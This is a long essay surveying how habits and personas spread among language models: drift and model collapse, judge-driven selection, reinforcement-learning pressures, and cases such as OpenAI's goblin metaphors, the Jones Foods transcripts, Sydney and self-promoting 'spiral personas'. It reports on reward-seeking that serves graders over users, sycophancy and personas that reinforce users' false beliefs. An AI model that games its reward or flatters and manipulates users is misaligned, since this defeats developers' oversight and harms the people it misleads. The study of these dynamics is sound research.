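Psychologists study attraction in people with a version of the game of telephone, in which each person hears a story and retells it to the next. Perez and colleagues did this with language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). Each model received a text and an instruction, such as to rephrase the text or take inspiration from it, and the next model in the chain received only its output. If there are attractors, chains that start from very different texts should end with similar texts.

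The study tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. Convergence was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. These are broad properties, so two chains could converge on the same level of toxicity even if the stories in them were different.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT material from five earlier studies of people. Like people, it favored content that was negative, social, about threats, in line with gender stereotypes, or biologically counterintuitive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such content is common in the training data. If so, a frightening story has an advantage with both human readers and models, and several models may produce it without having copied it from each other.

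Chains can also separate the features that models inherit from those they arrive at independently. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), pairs of models communicated in an artificial language that began as random words, and each new generation learned part of the language that the previous one had used. In one of the more structured resulting languages, nearly all words for one object end in "su", words for two in "pepi" and words for three in "pitite". Models starting from other random words might well develop regular endings too, since regularity makes a language easier to learn, but they would be very unlikely to arrive at "pepi".

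Sperber proposed a way to tell whether people in a chain copy what they receive or rebuild it, and Scott-Phillips turned it into an experiment. People copy a drawing one after another. If the drawing is a meaningless scribble, small errors build up, so each copy looks most like its neighbors in the chain, and a stranger could put the shuffled drawings back roughly in order. If it is a five-pointed star, everyone recognizes a star and draws their own, so errors don't build up and the order can't be recovered from the drawings. Anyone with a series of dated persona prompts, each supposedly adapted from an earlier one, could apply the same test.

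All the chains of language models described here run through prompts, and the models' weights never change. Each text therefore has a single known parent that the next model can read in full, which isn't true of text that passes through training. Training can also move the attractors. If models make stories more cheerful and their successors train on those stories, the successors may have a stronger tendency to do the same, and a chain of prompts with fixed weights wouldn't reveal that change. Each text in a simple chain also has only one successor, so no text can leave more descendants than another, and changes along the chain aren't due to selection between texts.

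### Telling descent from independent production

The most direct test of descent is to change something arbitrary in the source and see whether the change appears in the output. Hintze's string passed this test with the accidental "evs." When nobody can alter the source, the next best evidence is a detail unlikely to be invented independently. One such detail, the fictional chicken company Jones Foods, is strong evidence for where Claude Opus 4 got the idea.

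A name like "Nova" is much weaker evidence of descent. Suppose that models left to themselves give that name to one persona in 20. Finding it in two personas is at most 20 times more likely if one inherited it from the other than if they came up with it separately. For a random string of eight letters, it would be about 200 billion times more likely. But a missing marker is poor evidence against descent, because a model may correct an odd spelling, as the student in the lecture does, and still have learned everything else from the text that contained it.

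A marker shared by two texts can't show which is the parent, or whether both got it from a third. Dates can help, because a model can't have learned a persona in training from transcripts written after its training data was collected. The weights of a released model don't change, so researchers can give the same prompt to an open model trained before the transcripts appeared and to one trained after. If the older model produces the persona just as readily, the transcripts weren't needed. If only the newer model does, the transcripts may be the cause, but the newer model probably also differs in size and post-training. The earliest known example may also not be the first, since most conversations with chatbots are private.

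The best evidence would come from training matched models with and without the suspected source, as Wei and colleagues did with inserted passages. Researchers can't run this comparison on people, because they can't raise the same child twice, and Aunger thought that memes would remain doubtful until someone could show the mechanism that copies them between people. If a persona appeared in 2% of test conversations with a model trained without the transcripts, and in 6% with a model trained on them, a third of its appearances in the second model would have happened without the transcripts.

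A better test would be to invent several versions of the persona, with different names and mottos, and put each into a different model's corpus. If each model reproduced its own version, the differences would be heritable, as selection requires. If every model produced the same character regardless of which version was in its corpus, the texts would more likely be triggering a character the models already tended to produce than being copied.

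These experiments are hard to do at full scale. Pretraining a large model twice is very expensive, and a small one may not be able to sustain a convincing persona. Researchers would also have to find and remove news stories and commentary about the persona, as well as the transcripts. But the results would be useful to developers as well as philosophers. If a persona appears just as often in models trained without any text about it, because they can assemble it from old science fiction, filtering out the transcripts won't get rid of it.

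## When does recirculated text change by chance, and when by selection?

A phrase can become more common by chance, through drift, even if it is no better at spreading than its rivals. Suppose two slogans appear on ten pages each, and a crawler happens to save seven pages with the first and three with the second. A model trained on the saved pages will write the first slogan more often. Before attributing a phrase's rise to selection, we need to know how much it could have risen by chance alone.

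### Copying without favorites

Riis works this out for a corpus in which no word has any advantage. In the simplest version, a model is just a list of how often each word occurs, and it writes by drawing words at random in those proportions. In each generation, a batch of M newly drawn words replaces a fraction α of the corpus, the replacement share. If a word now makes up a fraction μ of the corpus, then in the next generation:

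- its expected frequency is still μ;
- the variance of its frequency is α²μ(1 − μ)/M;
- the chance that the new batch doesn't contain it at all is (1 − μ)^M.

If a word occurs once in every 10,000 and a batch of 100,000 new words replaces a quarter of the corpus (α = 0.25), the batch should contain the word about 10 times, give or take 3. The word's frequency in the batch therefore typically differs from its old frequency by about a third, but its frequency in the whole corpus changes by only about 8%, because three quarters of the text stays the same. The chance that the batch lacks the word is about 1 in 22,000, but it is 37% for a word that occurs only once in every 100,000. Even if the batch lacks a word, the word disappears from the corpus only if α = 1, because otherwise the old text still contains it.

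With full replacement, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, which population geneticists have used since around 1930 to describe how genes become more or less common by chance. Drawing a word in proportion to its frequency is the same as picking one of the M old words at random and copying it. Each new word therefore has a single parent, and chance alone determines how many copies, if any, each old word leaves.

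In the long run, drift removes all variety. Under full replacement, a word that starts with k of the M places eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M, and otherwise takes over the whole corpus. In an appendix, Riis also chooses at random which old words stay, and shows that this probability is then the same for any replacement share α above zero, so a lower share only delays the outcome.

In a corpus of 100,000 words, even full replacement would take about 69,000 generations to halve the chance that two randomly chosen words differ. Rare words disappear much sooner. Riis ran the loop for 12 generations on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. The table shows how much of the original text survived for two of the three writers.

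| Surviving after 12 generations | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle: different words | 86% | 84% | 47% |
| Doyle: three-word sequences | 72% | 68% | 21% |
| Austen: different words | 85% | 82% | 45% |
| Austen: three-word sequences | 66% | 62% | 17% |

Sequences disappear faster than single words because all the words in a sequence must survive and occur again in the same order. When the model has no record of what followed a pair of words, it chooses the next word based only on the last one, and its prose becomes more generic. Drift also removes mistakes. When Riis added nonstandard spellings to Austen's text, the standard spellings became more common over the generations, but some of Austen's own rare words disappeared too.

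From α = 0.5 to α = 1, the loss of Doyle's vocabulary more than triples. This is a larger increase than the theory suggests, since the variance given by the appendix's formula rises by only a third. One possible reason is that the theory assumes a fresh random selection of old words is kept each time, while the experiments may have kept much the same block of text. Any of Doyle's words in a block that is always kept would never be lost.

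### How strong is chance in a real corpus?

Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. A word that occurs once per million tokens would appear 17 million times in that corpus. If a new corpus of the same size were drawn at random from the old one, the word's frequency would typically change by about 0.02%. In the Pew study's web pages, the "not just X" construction became 2.7 times as common within about three years, an increase too large for drift among words to have caused.

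A construction may become more common in recirculated text without selection, because models may write it more often than it appears in their training corpora. In the Price equation, this biased copying belongs to the transmission term.

Drift is also stronger when there are fewer independent draws, and there are far fewer draws than tokens. The 150,000 Jones Foods transcripts, for example, were closer to one draw than to 150,000. Much of the model-written text on the web may come from a small number of popular models. Suppose that ten models write equal amounts of text, four of them have some habit, and each of ten successors copies one of them at random. The habit's expected frequency is 40%, but it would typically end up about 15 percentage points higher or lower. A stylistic quirk could easily become common this way, just because the company behind one model did well commercially.

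Riis's generators are n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words by counting what followed them in the corpus. Riis doesn't claim that transformers, the neural networks behind current chatbots, obey the same equations. A pure n-gram model can never again write a word that has dropped out of its corpus, but a transformer can build a rare word from smaller tokens or bring it back when a user mentions it, so a loss is less likely to be permanent. The exact percentages from Doyle and Austen therefore shouldn't be applied to chatbots, but finite samples of chatbot text should also miss rare things more often than common ones.

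### Model collapse

Researchers usually discuss drift in text as "model collapse". The term became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes this early work as showing that repeated training on model output can erode the tails of a distribution (its rare forms) and reduce its diversity.

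*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse more broadly, as an error much larger than the model would have had after training on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could lose many rare words without collapsing, if losing them hardly affects its error.

Drift is only one cause of change. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes three kinds of error that build up over the generations. Statistical error, which is drift, comes from finite samples. Expressivity error arises when the model can't represent the data accurately, however much of it there is. Approximation error comes from limitations of the training procedure. The last two can push every generation in the same direction, whereas drift has no direction on average. They also don't necessarily remove rare forms. In *Quantifying Error Propagation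 and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a generator of the kind used for images produced an increasingly spread-out distribution when it got only 10% fresh data in each round.

The review describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. *Screening Collapse* adds that the outcome depends on how good the initial model was and how the amount of training data changes. It also distinguishes replacing old text from adding new text to it, since the two can have sharply different results.

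Riis's variance formula shows why accumulation limits random change. Suppose that each generation adds a batch of M words to a corpus that began with M human-written ones, and that nobody deletes anything, so no original word ever disappears. The new batch makes up half of the corpus in the first generation, then a third, then a quarter. Each generation adds variance in proportion to the square of this share, α², so the contributions are proportional to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, they total less than two thirds of the variance from one generation of full replacement.

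Errors that are always in the same direction are harder to limit. If every model overuses a phrase by the same amount compared with its corpus, the total shift in the phrase's frequency is proportional to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows slowly but without limit. After 100 generations, the frequency has moved by about four times one model's overuse, compared with 100 times under full replacement.

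This difference may explain part of a disagreement among researchers. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some found that error levels off when developers accumulate data, while others argued that accumulation only delays collapse, or that collapse persists even when real and synthetic text are mixed. Both sides could be right if they studied different kinds of error.

A growing corpus also protects rare words, even without real data. If each corpus completely replaces the last but is twice as large, a word that appears once has about an 80% chance of never disappearing. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a similar recent result, that models that repeatedly re-estimate a bell curve can avoid collapse even as real data vanish.

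Running the same loop several times can separate drift from biased copying, because chance scatters the runs while a bias moves them in the same direction. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), three lineages of models passed on a preference for owls through lists of numbers, the hidden kind of inheritance that Cloud and colleagues discovered. In the first generation after the switch to numbers, 56% of answers across the three lineages expressed the preference. By the tenth, 18%, 20% and 25% did. Drift would be unlikely to leave all three so close together and so far below their starting average. More probably, each copying step lost some of the trait, with most of the loss in the early steps. An internal measurement of the preference fell less than its expression did, so a model can carry more of a trait than its answers show.

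### Choosing what to publish

Drift and biased copying can happen without anyone preferring one text to another. Riis adds preference through rules for what agents, the human or machine writers in the model, publish. Under descriptive publication, agents publish what the existing corpus makes likely. They may think ahead to any extent, but they apply no standard to the result. Under normative publication, they score or check a text against a standard before publishing it. The standard can be external, such as a software test, or internal, such as whether a proof is valid.

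Suppose that a word has probability p of coming next, and that texts which continue with it pass the check with probability w. Among the texts that pass, its probability is

q = pw/V

where V is the average chance of passing. If a phrase comes next 40% of the time and then passes 90% of the time, while the alternatives pass 60% of the time, V is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 and q is 0.36/0.72, or 50%. This is the same rise, from 40% to 50%, that selection produced in the ten-text example, because passing 90% of the time instead of 60% is also a 1.5-fold advantage. The formula works for any standard, including how likely readers are to share a text. "Normative" therefore doesn't have to mean that the standard is a good one.

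Riis calls both kinds of publication selection. By Lewontin's conditions, only the normative kind qualifies, since under descriptive publication no variant has an advantage.

Chance and selection preserve different structure. Given the endless sequence 001001001…, an agent that looks only at the previous symbol learns that 0 always follows 1, and that 0 and 1 are equally likely after 0. It therefore sometimes writes 000 or 101, which never occur in the original. If such agents keep publishing whatever they write, the corpus soon contains nothing that requires a memory longer than one symbol. Riis calls such a corpus shallow. If a checker rejected every text containing 000 or 101, only the original pattern would get through. The agents would still have short memories, but the corpus would retain a pattern they couldn't reliably produce by themselves.

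In ordinary language, the longer pattern might correspond to an argument whose conclusion depends on something said three pages earlier. Riis proves that descriptive publication can settle only on shallow text. Normative publication can settle on deeper text if the standard requires depth and is soft, meaning that near misses are less likely to be published but still can be. A later model trained on the published text learns the pattern that selection produced, without repeating the check.

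Selection can also reduce variety. In a run on Doyle's fiction, Riis favored continuations that the model could extend by five more words without falling back on a shorter memory. The model fell back less often, but the text became more repetitive.

Riis compared the two rules in a small artificial language with five symbols. Ordinary agents looked at blocks of three symbols and contributed 20% of each new corpus. The other 80% came from agents that used blocks of five. Under the descriptive rule, these agents recycled five-symbol blocks already in the corpus. Under the normative rule, they published blocks from a fixed target list. After 40 generations, Riis measured how far the corpus was from anything a three-symbol model could write, using the extra information needed to encode a block with such a model. This gap was practically zero under the descriptive rule and 2.57 bits per block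 under the normative rule.

The title printed on Riis's plot gives the normative gap as 0.109, not 2.57 bits. A change of units can't explain the mismatch, because 2.57 bits is 1.78 nats, the other common unit. Riis also reports that the probabilities of the blocks differed by 1.47 in total, out of a maximum of 2. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that difference requires a gap of at least 1.47²/(2 ln 2), or about 1.56 bits. If the 1.47 is correct, 0.109 is too small in either unit, while 2.57 bits is consistent with it. The title may be left over from another run.

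The experiment is weaker evidence about selection than the theorem is. Its normative agents took 80% of every new corpus from a target fixed at the start, instead of choosing among texts generated from the corpus, so the deeper structure would have persisted even if nothing had been inherited. A test closer to the text loop would have agents write many candidates and publish only the better ones.

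### A judge that picks the training data

*Value Dynamics*, a five-week project from 2026, did this with real language models. It fine-tuned two small ones, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have a particular trait, such as a preference for risky gambles. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. After each round, the project measured the trait on separate prompts.

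Plant and animal breeders have a simple formula for this situation, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the chosen parents' advantage that reappears in their offspring. For example, if a gardener's tomatoes average 100 grams and the plants chosen for seed average 120, S is 20 grams. With a heritability of 0.4, R is 8 grams, so the next crop should average 108. S corresponds to the selection term in the Price equation, and the 12 grams that don't reappear are a negative transmission term.

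In the judging loop, S is the average trait value of the two kept answers minus that of all six. The project estimated S by multiplying the spread, which is the standard deviation of the six trait values, by the agreement, which is the correlation between those values and the judge's preferences. If three of the six answers choose the gamble, the spread is 0.5. A judge whose only preference is for gambling has an agreement of 1 and keeps two gambling answers, so the average rises from 0.5 to 1, which matches the estimate of 0.5 × 1. If all six answers choose the gamble, the spread is zero and the judge's preferences can't change the average.

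Across 367 rounds, multiplying spread by agreement reconstructed the actual selection differentials well, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). The product needs no further factor because each round kept two of six, and the top two of six random draws from a bell curve average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to 1.

The project predicted each next round by assuming that the model moves all the way to the average of the kept answers, which amounts to a heritability of 1. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. The improvement is modest for a single round but accumulates over a run. From first-round measurements alone, the project forecast a run's final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Most of the movement came early,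 and the runs then leveled off.

Chance still played a part. Simulated runs looked much like the real ones when they included random variation in the sampled answers, the judge's choices and the results of training. They changed direction 1.22 times per run on average, compared with 1.20 for the real runs, and their final values were about equally scattered. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the trait rose in some and fell in others. Training had changed the answers the judge saw, which changed the judge's agreement with the trait. A small accident early in a run could therefore change the direction of later selection, which no forecast from the first round could account for.

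Two interventions worked as the equation predicts. When a model's answers had become too similar for the judge to have any effect, adding answers from the original model restored the variation, and the trait began to change again. In another run that had become very risk-seeking, replacing the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the trend. The project tried each intervention only once.

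This is stronger evidence of selection than any count of phrases on the web, because the project observed the candidates, the choice and the result. The judge chose deliberately, but artificial selection counts too. The main limits are that the project used small models and short runs, and measured only risk preference and how the models described the security of their own code. Each model also learned almost exclusively from the chosen answers, so a heritability near 1 is plausible in this project but not for a web page mixed into trillions of tokens.

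### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning?

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation also applies to the reinforcement learning developers usually use. The population is all the answers a model could give, weighted by their probability. An answer's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A flattering answer remains flattering when the model's weights change, so for any trait that depends only on the text, the transmission term is zero and all the change comes from the selection term.

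A trait that the reward ignores can therefore spread if it tends to occur in answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and it resembles the spread of "tapestry" on a popular recipe site. In a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they rewarded only quality. A trait became more common if it was associated with quality and rarer if it was associated with poor answers. A trait that no answer had could not spread, even if it would have been strongly associated with quality.

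They also trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from the user in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured change.

The equation is true of any population, so that match is not very surprising. Here the equation is used to show, from the model's probabilities, which answers became more likely and whether they had the trait. "Hitchhiking" may also be the wrong name for this case. A weak model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so it earns more reward by following hints that are right 50% of the time. By Godfrey-Smith's causal test, this is direct selection for following hints, even though the developers never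 meant to reward it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes these pressures quantitatively, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader wants and does that.

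Variety would matter because it limits how often training can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind of task. For example, if developers spread 10,000 training steps evenly over 10 kinds of task, training can reinforce such a trick in at most 1,000 steps. With 1,000 kinds of task, the limit falls to 10. A strategy that works on every kind of task can be reinforced in all 10,000 steps in both cases.

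An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. There, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks were diverse enough. The diversity needed followed roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied it by a roughly constant factor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking isn't especially privileged among the motivations that training might favor in this way. For example, a model could also aim for whatever gets its individual actions reinforced.

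*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives some evidence from four versions of a large model, OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. The researchers call reward-seeking a "natural attractor", but they propose that it arises because the grader rewards it, which makes it a product of selection rather than attraction in Sperber's sense. The result fits the prediction but doesn't test the part about variety, which would require several runs with the same amount of computing power and different numbers of tasks.

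## What do recorded cases of spreading habits show?

Researchers studying traits in reinforcement learning chose in advance which ones to track. At OpenAI, a habit that nobody was tracking spread through several commercial models, and the company later worked out much of what had happened. Other habits have spread through the web, by accident or with the help of enthusiastic users. For each case, we need to know what varied, what later texts or models inherited and how, whether the habit spread because of its own characteristics, and what else could explain its spread.

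### Goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1. In November 2025, after users complained that the new model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

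Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including one called Nerdy, whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI reasons that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if ChatGPT had simply picked up a trend from the internet.

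The instructions to be playful explain some of this, but a model can be playful without mentioning goblins. The rest came from training, in which OpenAI used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, audited that reward by comparing answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the answers with creature words tended to score higher.

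So the answers varied, and those with goblins had an advantage. It is less certain that the goblins caused the advantage. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, but playful answers may simply contain more goblins than dull ones, in which case playfulness was rewarded and the word spread with it. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again would help settle this. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

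OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins also became more common without them. The company tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower level without the instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit rewarded in one can spread to the other.

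OpenAI measured both the reward's bias and the transfer between conditions, but it inferred the further step that would make the case a text loop. Developers often save answers a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for fine-tuning. If the saved answers mention goblins more than usual, the next model learns to mention them more too, and some of its answers become examples in turn.

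Two observations support this. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further checks also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 also mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

This is what we would expect if GPT-5.5 had inherited the habit from older models' text. But "many examples" could still be a tiny fraction of the data, and OpenAI hasn't reported training a version without them. A simpler explanation is that the same reward may have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, because OpenAI began training it before finding the cause of the goblins. GPT-5.5 would then have learned the habit regardless of what its fine-tuning examples contained.

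OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction against goblins. Because it removed the reward and the creature words together, a drop in goblins in later models won't show which removal mattered.

### Can reused text strengthen a habit without a reward?

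*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) bears on the part of the loop that OpenAI inferred. It tests, in smaller models, whether a habit grows when models repeatedly learn from their predecessors' text. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers gave open models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical "bliss" persona that talks about the Spiral and the Flame. Each model wrote a set of answers, a fresh copy of the original model trained on them, and the new model wrote the next set.

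An AI judge scored each trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait's score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. Most traits held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

The exceptions were fragile. In one setting, the optimistic trait grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but fell almost to zero within six cycles when the model had learned it from 26. Growth also tended to ruin the text, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emojis. With more data, the bliss persona lasted for 20 cycles without getting stronger.

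Traits grew much more reliably when the researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. They always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. The trait often kept growing if each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, but mostly didn't if each cycle started again from the original weights.

The runs without a preference measure only the transmission term of the Price equation, because every answer had the same chance of entering the next training set. That term was usually near zero or negative. This suggests that old answers in the fine-tuning data could preserve the goblin habit from one model to the next, but that a further increase probably needed a reward or some other preference. The comparison is loose, since the experiment used far less data than OpenAI does, and its largest model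 had 32 billion parameters. Still, it makes the direct effect of the reward a more likely explanation for GPT-5.5's extra goblins than the reused text alone.

### A phrase born of two accidents

Some oddities have entered models from the web without anyone rewarding them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the history of "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds technical but means nothing. Two bacteriology papers from the 1950s had "vegetative" in one column and "electron" in the next, and the process that digitized them ran the columns together. The phrase then appeared in English in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

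Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently wrote the nonsense term, but the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still wrote it. Based on what is known about their training data, the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl.

A model is unlikely to produce this phrase independently, so it is a good but imperfect marker of inheritance. People had already produced it twice by unrelated accidents. GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, so it may have memorized the scanned text better, as well as having been trained on more of it.

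GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could each have learned the phrase from the same old scans, so its presence in several generations of models doesn't show that it passed from one model's output into another's training data. The test shows that a model can continue a damaged passage, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would put the phrase into a new paper.

In April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers containing the phrase. Language models may have written it into some of them, but it could also have spread without a model if paper mills, businesses that produce fake research papers for sale, reused each other's text. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes the phrase as a "fingerprint" of paper mills.

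The phrase shows no sign of having an advantage of its own. It may get past careless reviewers because it sounds plausible, but the correct term, "scanning electron microscopy", also gets past them. Since the error was discovered, publishers have retracted or corrected some of the papers, while news stories about it have added new copies of the phrase to the web. A filter that removed every page with the phrase would remove those stories too.

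### Jones Foods and the wrong maker

The Jones Foods transcripts are a clearer case of one model's text affecting another. A different model wrote them, and they led Claude Opus 4 to treat fiction as fact. They also seem to have influenced some of the goals that its early versions stated when Anthropic asked.

To remove the habit, Anthropic gave prompts from the original experiments to Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts hadn't influenced, and trained Opus 4 on its responses. This largely, but not completely, got rid of the false memories. The company also ran several small experiments to look for wider effects on behavior and concluded that they were very unlikely. For example, the repaired model acted no less aligned when prompted with the transcripts' unusual scratchpad format.

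Opus 4's inheritance was therefore quite narrow. Anthropic now adds "canary strings" to the transcripts it publishes. These machine-readable codes let developers find a text and leave it out of pretraining. A canary string lowers a text's chance of having descendants, but only if developers look for it.

Mistakes about who made a model are far more common. In December 2023, a user of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a refusal in which Grok cited OpenAI's use case policy. Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok at xAI, explained that the web is full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally picked some of it up, The Hindu reported.

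The Chinese developer DeepSeek has described the same route. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says that it used no synthetic data for its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that some of the web pages it used contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that its base model would have taken in AI-generated text from the web. On either account, R1 would have inherited something from OpenAI's models.

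A model can also name the wrong maker without having learned from any other model's text. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gives the example of a model that claims OpenAI developed it because its training data mentions OpenAI so often. A chatbot trained on thousands of articles about ChatGPT might name OpenAI because that is the most likely answer. Grok's refusal is better evidence of descent than a bare "OpenAI made me" would be, because news articles often mention OpenAI but seldom contain refusals that cite its policies.

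In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models indirect questions about their identity. They hid the questions in stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up when a model avoided answering. Some models almost never claimed a false identity, while others did so in most conversations. The rate of false claims fell sharply between successive versions of two Chinese model families, Kimi and Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that developers may have trained the newer versions more firmly on their identity, though they haven't confirmed this.

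Nobody prefers a chatbot that is wrong about its own maker. The error most likely spread because ChatGPT was popular and left a great deal of text behind, much as "tapestry" spread on the recipe site. Developers who notice the error have good reason to remove it. A trait can therefore become common through inheritance even when it is, if anything, a disadvantage.

### Sydney after Bing

Sydney's character probably did help it spread. Microsoft changed Bing within weeks of the persona's appearance in early 2023, and users could no longer elicit it there. By then its conversations had spread to social networks, blogs and newspapers, and from there they entered the training data of later models.

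Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, built a collection of 4,536 texts for studying what those models had learned. They asked 12 models to write fables about pairs of animals with a hidden message, for instance about humans and AI living together. Each model wrote under three conditions: without instructions, with the long instructions Microsoft originally gave Bing, and with only the sentence "You are Sydney". In the third condition, the character has to come almost entirely from the model's weights, because the prompt contains only its name.

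The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because Microsoft had set the sampling method badly. Milička and Bednářová found the same habit in newer models that had no such fault, which suggests that a quite specific trait was passed on. In one fable by Claude 4.5 Sonnet's Sydney, two characters each make a row of short confessions of the form "I'm confused. I'm afraid." If the models learned this from Sydney's transcripts, they inherited an accidental habit whose original cause was gone, like the harmless typo passed down through Hintze's strings.

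The example isn't conclusive, because chatbots often use parallel phrases anyway. Milička and Bednářová offer it as an illustration, not a full analysis of style. But their collection includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came before Sydney was famous. Anyone could therefore count such repetitions with and without the name "Sydney", in models from before and after the publicity. If only the later models repeat themselves more under that name, the case for inheritance becomes strong.

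The collection also shows how easily models converge. When a fable contains an octopus, the models tend to make it stand for the AI, and some call it Loom. They may have learned this from each other's text, or they may have reached the same metaphor separately, since an octopus has many arms and weaving is a favorite image for AI.

Microsoft gave Sydney and Bing's ordinary, polite manner the same enormous audience, but only Sydney inspired a newspaper column and a lasting following. People wrote about Sydney because it was strange and seemed sincere. By Godfrey-Smith's causal test, that counts as an advantage due to the persona itself, though the evidence is a single episode. There is no evidence that Sydney became more common from one model to the next. Milička and Bednářová had to ask for it by name, so their texts show that models can still produce it, but not how often they do so unprompted.

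### Spiral personas

The strongest candidate for a persona that promotes its own copying appeared in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot characters that claimed to have awakened, wrote about spirals, recursion and an inner flame, and encouraged their users to tell others. Lopez named them spiral personas and called most of them parasitic because they reinforced their users' false beliefs.

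Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites. When readers asked for numbers, Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and made an informed guess, not calculated from a sample, that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. People who used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or brain injury, or were interested in mysticism seemed especially likely to be affected.

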